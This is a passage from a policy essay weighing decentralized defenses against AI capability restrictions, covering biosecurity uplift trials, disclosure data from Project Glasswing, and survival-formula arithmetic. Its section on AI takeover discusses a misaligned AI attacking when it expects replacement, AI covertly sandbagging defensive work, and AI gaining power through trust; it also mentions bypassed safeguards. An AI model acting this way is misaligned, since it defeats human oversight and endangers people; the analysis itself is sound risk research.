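An attack on a power grid can harm people who had no chance to protect themselves. On April 28, 2025, most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, and operators restored the grid within about 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the blackout to rising voltage that made generators disconnect one after another, which pushed the voltage up further. An attacker might aim for the same chain reaction, although this blackout wasn't caused by a cyberattack. A hospital with a generator could keep its power on but couldn't prevent the blackout.

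Whether the loss from a power failure is bounded depends mostly on how quickly service returns. A day without power is expensive, but months without it could kill many people as water, heating and medicine ran short. Large failures are too rare for operators to learn much from them, so operators have to rely on drills and near misses. Payment systems are similar. A shop can accept cash, but it can't repair the network that settles transfers between banks. Both systems already have central operators and regulators, and better protection would require them to spend more and set stricter standards, but not to control who may have an AI model.

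Influence campaigns differ because they target people's opinions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Buterin wants many separate sources of information, and AI assistants that are loyal to their users and run on the users' own devices. He admits that getting everyone to use such an assistant would be very hard, but thinks it would help a great deal if politicians, civil servants and programmers did. A voter can use one without anyone's permission, but voters who don't use one can still decide the election. Still, deception isn't a weakest-link problem, because a lie that persuades one voter doesn't cancel everyone else's vote.

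It's hard to learn from failures to stop influence campaigns, because it's hard to tell whether a campaign changed an election. The damage is usually limited, since voters can choose differently next time, unless the winner abolishes elections. Giving a central authority the power to decide what is true would be a dangerous remedy, because whoever captured it could run a more effective influence campaign than anyone else.

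| Threat | Is one loss bounded? | Frequent enough to learn from? | Can the owner act alone? | Depends on the weakest party? | Defenses in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fraud | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Late, but cheap and quick to adopt |
| Ordinary intrusion | Usually | Yes | Partly | Yes, inside a network | Only where updates are fast |
| Power and payments | If service returns quickly | No | No, except for backups | Often | Partly, because equipment is slow to replace |
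| Influence campaigns | Usually | Attempts yes, effects no | Partly | No | Partly |
| Drones | Usually, except for large swarms | In war | Only with passive protection | No | For slow drones |
| Engineered pandemic | No | No | Partly | Yes for suppliers, no for spread | Not yet |

Decentralized defense works best against the threats in the first two rows. Those in the middle rows require institutions that mostly exist already. The last row is the hardest case for replacing central control with decentralized defense.

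### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Covid was not designed to kill, but it caused about 15 million more deaths than normal by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization. An engineered disease might do much worse. How soon defenses are needed depends partly on how many people AI makes capable of such an attack. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that scientists have used AI models to design entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

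The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group was taught the methods, and participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work them out.

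Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

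This is mildly reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The work was also easier in some ways than a real attack, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. On the other hand, the trial may have understated what AI can do, because participants had just four hours of training in using the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model.

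AI helped little even though o3, one of the models in use at the time, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). One explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that are hard to put into words. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND later studied the transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. That makes the result less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice much faster than they can teach someone to handle cells through a chat window.

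Results are more worrying for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. Trained people may gain more than novices because they can recognize a mistake. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the users Anthropic blocked over possible biological weapons work were scientists.

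### What developers say of newer models

No trial of comparable size has tested late-2026 models with novices in a laboratory. Since July 2026, OpenAI has treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk, a level that requires extra safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model, released in November, was highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump. An early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

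Reflection, another developer, reported a trial in November in which novices wrote plans with help from either its Beam model or Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial had few participants and one extreme result, it covered a single disease agent, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. A comparison of two models also can't show by itself that neither one helps.

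Other tests suggest the practical barrier may shrink. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at interpreting messy data from routine experiments, though it still has weaknesses. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulated test, using harmless organisms, of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do on its own. If machines could do that work in real laboratories, novices' clumsiness would matter much less.

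Toner wrote in 2025 that people could already clearly foresee models helping novices make known disease agents, so the adaptation buffer for that danger had begun. The trial suggests that the buffer had not ended by that summer, but it can't show how much time is left.

### Masks and cleaner air

A respirator, such as an N95 mask, filters the air its wearer breathes. American safety regulators assume that a well-fitted one cuts exposure about tenfold. Leaks around the edges matter more than filter quality. A disposable mask costs about a dollar, while a reusable rubber one costs perhaps $30 and can last for years with new filters.

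Masks are the biological defense that a household can most easily use alone, because a mask protects its wearer even if the neighbors have none. But households can't all buy masks in the week an outbreak begins. In March 2020, the US government's stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year. Firms have little reason to pay for stock they may never use, so governments have to buy it or require employers to keep it. For example, reusable masks for 50 million essential workers at $30 each would cost $1.5 billion. In 2025, Toner still listed stockpiling among the things governments should do more of.

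The three main ways to clean indoor air are to replace it through ventilation, filter out particles, and disinfect it with ultraviolet lamps. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to the rate at which the air is cleaned. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a 200-cubic-meter classroom twice an hour. Adding filters that clean the same volume six times an hour would cut the concentration to a quarter, which is the reduction Buterin assumes for better air. Three portable air cleaners could do this for under $1,000, plus electricity and replacement filters. They would give less protection to two children talking face to face, because germs can pass between them before mixing into the room's air.

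ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, already has a standard of about 70 cubic meters of clean air an hour for each person in a classroom when the risk of infection is high. For 30 people in a room of about 200 cubic meters, that means changing the air about ten times an hour. The standard is voluntary unless a local authority adopts it. Buterin saw growing recognition of healthy indoor air in January 2025, but there is no good count of the buildings that meet the standard. Owners and families can improve the air in their own buildings and homes, but schools and hospitals need public money, and tenants may need a building code because they can't change the ventilation themselves.

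### Early detection and rapid countermeasures

Early detection gives every other defense more time. The usual laboratory test, PCR, finds a virus by copying a genetic sequence that the tester already knows, so it can miss a new one. A laboratory can instead read all the genetic fragments in a sewage sample and look for something unfamiliar that is growing. This takes a lot of reading. Suppose one fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus when 0.1% of people are infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would expect to find only ten. At $2,000 per sample, testing 50 sites every day would cost $36.5 million a year. (These figures are illustrative.)

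Monitoring sewage for outbreaks would be cheap for a government, but no household would buy it. If an outbreak doubles every four days, detecting it when 0.1% of the population is infected instead of 1% gives everyone about 13 more days to respond. In 2025, KFF Health News reported that the American sewage monitoring network covered about 147 million people, well under half the population. Most of its tests are for known diseases. Private firms are developing new tools. Radical Numerics claims that its AI model can identify natural and engineered disease agents offline, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

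Vaccines and drugs are the last defenses to arrive. The first Covid vaccine to complete a large trial won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. A vaccine in 100 days would still be too late on its own. If cases doubled every four days, one case would become more than 30 million in that time. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become 32.

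AI may speed up an early step in drug development, designing a molecule that attaches to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to five targets. Redesigned antibodies also kept their ability to attach, though specialized models helped with some of the work. AI does less to shorten the later steps of testing the drug on people, manufacturing it and delivering it.

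Governments are starting to pay for this research. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A private company could design a vaccine without the state, but it would need a regulator's approval, and it might not build spare factories for a disease that may never come.

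None of these defenses requires control over AI models. But they aren't yet widespread, and Buterin agrees that many of his proposals look unrealistic on a short timeline. If dangerous AI help for novices became widely available in 2027, most people would face the next pandemic with roughly the protection they have now.

### When the attacker is the AI

Toner says her argument does not apply to takeover by AI. People have long experience of adapting to new weapons used by other people, but none of adapting to machines smarter than they are. Takeover also concerns the most capable systems, so it is a frontier problem rather than a fixed-capability one. The answers to most of the five questions count against relying on decentralized defense here, because the loss is unbounded, nobody can learn from a completed takeover, and a single careless developer might cause one.

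*AI 2027* describes a misaligned AI that quietly infects almost everyone and then kills most of them within hours. Buterin thinks widespread sensors would make a silent infection much harder and clean air would slow its spread. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but argues that even a good chance of the attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

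Deterrence is weakest against an AI with little to lose. Suppose an AI valued complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and a failed attack at zero. It would attack only if it thought its chance of success was above 60%. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might value its position at 5, and would attack at any chance above 5%.

Kokotajlo replies that if every superintelligent AI is misaligned, humans would be asking the same AIs they need protection from to design the sensors and vaccines. Those AIs could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would work, and nobody could tell this from an honest difference of opinion. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, adds that having many developers may not help. They train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so their AIs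 could all be misaligned in the same way (a common-mode failure).

The researcher Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He suggests that a worried company could ask human experts for their 50 best defensive ideas and compare these with the AI's list. A glaring omission would suggest that the AI was holding back, and the company could then train it not to. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on what an omission meant. He concedes that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted to build defenses, but in his scenario the leaders trust it.

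His objection is very strong against a plan to get defenses later from systems that may be hostile, but much weaker against defenses that people build first. A city can install air filters today, and a technician can check them with a particle counter. Buterin's case is therefore strongest for simple, physical protection that humans can test and that needs no updates from an AI. It is weakest for the personal assistants and instant vaccines he also hopes for, because those would need an advanced AI that people could trust.

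Even perfect filters would block only some of the ways an AI could gain power. Buterin's conditions for decentralized defense to work are that local authorities keep control of physical security, that the AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and that it can't persuade people to stop defending themselves. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the company and the government already trust the AI, so it could gain control of much of this security and defense without attacking anyone. Good defenses would make it harder for an AI to take power by force, but they can't stop people from giving it power voluntarily.

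## Whether defenses and restrictions replace or reinforce each other

Defenses against an engineered pandemic are not ready yet, and many hospitals will keep using computers that nobody can fix. Governments and AI companies therefore have to decide how much to restrict dangerous AI capabilities as well. That decision depends partly on how restrictions and defenses affect each other. Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of adding the other, and complements if it raises that value. Two good locks on the same door are substitutes, because either would stop most burglars. An alarm and a guard are complements, because the alarm achieves little unless someone responds to it.

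Two measures can both be worth having even if they are substitutes. A second lock adds less security than the first, but it may still be worth $20.

### How the level of danger changes the answer

In the survival formula, the chance that no attack succeeds is exp(−*NaqT*), where *NaqT* is the expected number of catastrophes. A restriction that halves the number of capable actors halves *NaqT*, and so does a defense that halves the leak rate. The table shows how many percentage points each halving adds to the chance that no attack succeeds, at three illustrative levels of danger.

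| Expected catastrophes at the start | Chance of escape | After halving the number of capable actors | After also halving the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 13.5% (+11.7) | 36.8% (+23.3) |
| 1.92 | 14.7% | 38.3% (+23.6) | 61.9% (+23.6) |
| 0.4 | 67.0% | 81.9% (+14.8) | 90.5% (+8.6) |

At the highest risk level, either measure alone still leaves two expected catastrophes, so disaster remains very likely. Adding the second measure then reduces the chance of disaster by twice as much as the first did, which makes the two complements. At the lowest risk level they are substitutes, because the first measure removes almost half of the risk and less remains for the second to remove. If each measure halves the expected number of catastrophes, the two change from substitutes to complements when about 1.92 catastrophes are expected without either measure. For very small improvements, the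 change happens at exactly one.

People who think catastrophe is nearly certain without action therefore have the strongest reason to want both measures. But the formula doesn't by itself favor combining them, since halving the leak rate twice would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the same amount, from 1.8% to 36.8%. The case for combining them depends on cost. If the first halving by either method costs $1 billion and the second by the same method costs $5 billion, using each method once costs $2 billion, while using one method twice costs $6 billion. Costs probably rise like this, because defenders usually fix the easiest weaknesses first.

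The result also changes if society can absorb each loss, because the total number of successful attacks is then what matters. The first measure cuts that number from four to two, and the second cuts it from two to one. The second measure always prevents fewer attacks than the first, so the two are substitutes at every level of danger. Good defenses against fraud and ordinary break-ins therefore weaken the case for restriction. Defenses can strengthen that case only when a single successful attack would be intolerable.

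### What a delay is worth

Restricting a fixed capability mainly gives defenders time, which lowers the danger only if they use it. If a capability would spread in six months and a defense takes 18 months to deploy, a restriction that delays the spread by six months cuts society's exposure from 12 months to six. But if defenders start work six months late because the restriction seems secure, the exposure returns to 12 months.

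Speeding up a very slow defense can make a short delay much more valuable. Suppose each year of exposure brings one catastrophe on average. If the defense takes ten and a half years to deploy, the six-month delay cuts the exposure only from ten years to nine and a half, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays below 0.01%. If a faster defense reduces the exposure to one year, the same delay halves it and raises that chance from 37% to 61%. If the defense will be ready before the capability spreads, further delay adds no protection against that threat.

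Software companies already use short delays of this kind. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, often after 90 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from January 2027. The company expects other models to find the same flaws, so keeping them secret for longer would protect users less than it used to. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, Anthropic will agree a schedule with the maker, which is sensible because a 30-day deadline doesn't help if installing the fix takes a year.

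### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing, which is the best available test of whether defenders use the time a delayed release gives them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organizations got access. Willison, an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

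The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

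Much less is known about repairs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that, according to data from 33 organizations, more than 9,300 patches had come out, equal to about 7% of the flaws. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* points out that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the 7% figure is probably too low.

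The record for open-source software is more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the flaws it has reported to the volunteers and companies who maintain this software. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
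|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 6.6 flaws for every one that maintainers patched. If maintainers kept patching at the same average rate and no new reports arrived, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog. The dashboard doesn't show how many people installed the patches.

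The backlog of real flaws may be much smaller. Independent reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 such reports sent to cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. False reports take time that maintainers could have spent fixing real flaws.

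VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls the results a "staggering failure". It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, with 15 added between early September and early November. The dashboard's 629 is the better estimate of the total, because it includes fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. The ledger can also be out of date. It went from May until about the start of September without an update, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

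Even the higher figure shows that finding flaws was no longer the main obstacle. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic itself had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. More maintainers and reviewers would probably have helped more than another month of secrecy.

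Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. They didn't have to persuade volunteer maintainers to accept the fixes. Their work also shows that some useful repairs don't require a restricted model.

### How long the head start lasted

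Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made a similarly large jump in AISI's hacking tests in April, but it was also a closed model. The Stimson Center cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind closed ones. By October, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from around March or April on Epoch's cyber index. Mythos appeared at about the same time as those closed models, but it was unusually strong for its time, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos.

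The head start over people using open models therefore probably lasted at least half a year. That was long enough for Mozilla to repair Firefox, because it can send updates directly to its users. It was too short to clear the open-source backlog, and far too short to replace old hospital equipment.

The number of attacks the project prevented is harder to estimate. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly listed flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Successful repairs could explain this, but so could a lack of interest from attackers, who exploit few flaws of any kind. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers used 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, roughly the same share as for flaws in general. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

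### Who was left out

Few of the first partners were in power, water or healthcare. The June expansion added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some from those industries, and brought the total to about 200. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At most about one in a thousand of them had access to Mythos through the project. Many others benefited only indirectly, through fixes to software they already used.

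Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating break-ins and studying malicious software. Regional hospitals, city utilities, small security firms and individual researchers can apply.
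- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Individuals can't apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest limits and covers systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

OpenAI also has a version of GPT-6 Astra reserved for security work, which found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome. With two separate programs, a defender whom one company turns away can try the other, but so can an attacker with false papers. Screening customers who want hacking models is a weakest-link defense, like screening DNA orders, so each new program with equally strong models adds another company whose checks must work.

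### How each measure can weaken the other

Restriction can deny tools to defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 attempts at multistage cyberattacks. Ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. At the Defense Access level, safeguards blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. At the Red Team Access level, they blocked none and the model completed 34. The test shows that the levels differ as intended, but it doesn't measure how much honest work the safeguards stop, because every attempt was an attack. Ordinary customers can still review code, fix known flaws and search their own code for new ones.

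The events of the summer provide better evidence that restrictions can harm defenders. Safeguards on closed models hampered Hugging Face's investigation, and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off defenders along with everyone else.

In the survival formula, denying tools to defenders raises the leak rate. Suppose four catastrophes are expected, and a restriction halves the number of capable actors but raises the leak rate by 50%. The expected number falls to three, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether rises to 5.0%. If the leak rate had stayed the same, the expected number would have fallen to two and the chance would have risen to 13.5%. If the leak rate doubled, the restriction would achieve nothing. A restriction that gives most defenders access quickly is therefore much more useful than one that treats everyone as a suspect.

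Restriction may also draw money and attention away from defense. The Stimson Center argues that this has happened in the United States, citing the proposed cut to CISA's budget. It also says that the June executive order on screening frontier models contained only vague measures to improve security. The proposed cut is weak evidence that restriction diverted money from defense, because CISA had already stopped funding the warning center for state and local governments in autumn 2025, months before Mythos. An export-control letter also costs very little, so it can't divert much money.

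Glasswing is evidence against the claim about money. The restriction came with credits and donations for defenders, and alarm over Mythos prompted other companies to check their own code. The claim about attention is more plausible, because officials have limited time and a dramatic new model interests them more than routine software updates at a hospital. But testing either claim would require comparing similar governments or companies with and without restrictions, which the Stimson Center doesn't do.

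The opposite danger is that faith in defense weakens the case for restrictions. The Stimson Center, for example, rejects limits on open models partly because it wants society to become resilient instead, but it also expects an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. At the pace of repair seen so far, much of that resilience would arrive after the model. A government that accepted the argument could therefore lose a useful delay by giving up limits before defenses were ready to replace them.

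There is little direct evidence that such optimism has changed a decision. The closest case involves confidence in a model's safeguards rather than in the protection of potential targets. On June 2, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities safely. A week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, and officials soon learned of a way around them. The case shows that a developer's judgment can change quickly, but it does not show that the release was a mistake.

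### Two ways to divide the work

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps humanity alive if it does become global. In an engineered pandemic, keeping a dangerous AI model from an attacker would be prevention, masks and clean air would be response, and food stores for the survivors would be resilience. Advocates of defense often use "resilience" for any protection of potential targets, which obscures the difference between stopping an outbreak in one city and surviving a collapse everywhere.

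If each of the three layers fails half the time, a potential catastrophe leads to extinction 12.5% of the time. Halving one layer's failure rate lowers that chance by 6.25 percentage points, and then halving another's lowers it by a further 3.1. The layers are substitutes here because the example covers only one potential catastrophe. Over a long period with many threats, the same improvements could be complements, as in the first row of the survival table. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend investing significantly in all three layers. That can make sense whether the layers are substitutes or complements, because the first improvements to a neglected layer are often cheap.

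Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, follow a harm from its source to its consequences. They separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who has them from measures that adapt the rest of society:

| Stage | What a measure does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Changes what models can do | Leaving offensive cyber skills out of Kimi 3.1 |
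| Diffusion | Limits who can use a model | Project Glasswing |
| Use | Makes harmful use harder or more costly (avoidance) | Screening DNA orders |
| Initial harm | Makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed (defense) | Repairing a browser |
| Impact | Limits the damage after an attack succeeds (remedy) | Restoring files from backups |

Under this division, adapting to AI can include restrictions, since DNA screening counts as adaptation even though a supplier can refuse a customer.

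Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "complement" to controls on capabilities in the everyday sense that society needs both. Like Toner, they think controls will become less practical as training gets cheaper, and they add that controls block good uses along with bad ones. They compare this approach to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still happens. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

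Defenses against AI can depend on access to AI, which the comparison with climate misses. A sea wall works equally well however much carbon its builders emit, but a software company repairs its code faster if it can use the best model. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while holding fixed who has which capabilities. That definition makes defenses easier to distinguish from restrictions, but a decision about access changes both. When Anthropic admits a hospital to its program, it improves the hospital's defenses and also adds another place from which an attacker could steal access to the model.
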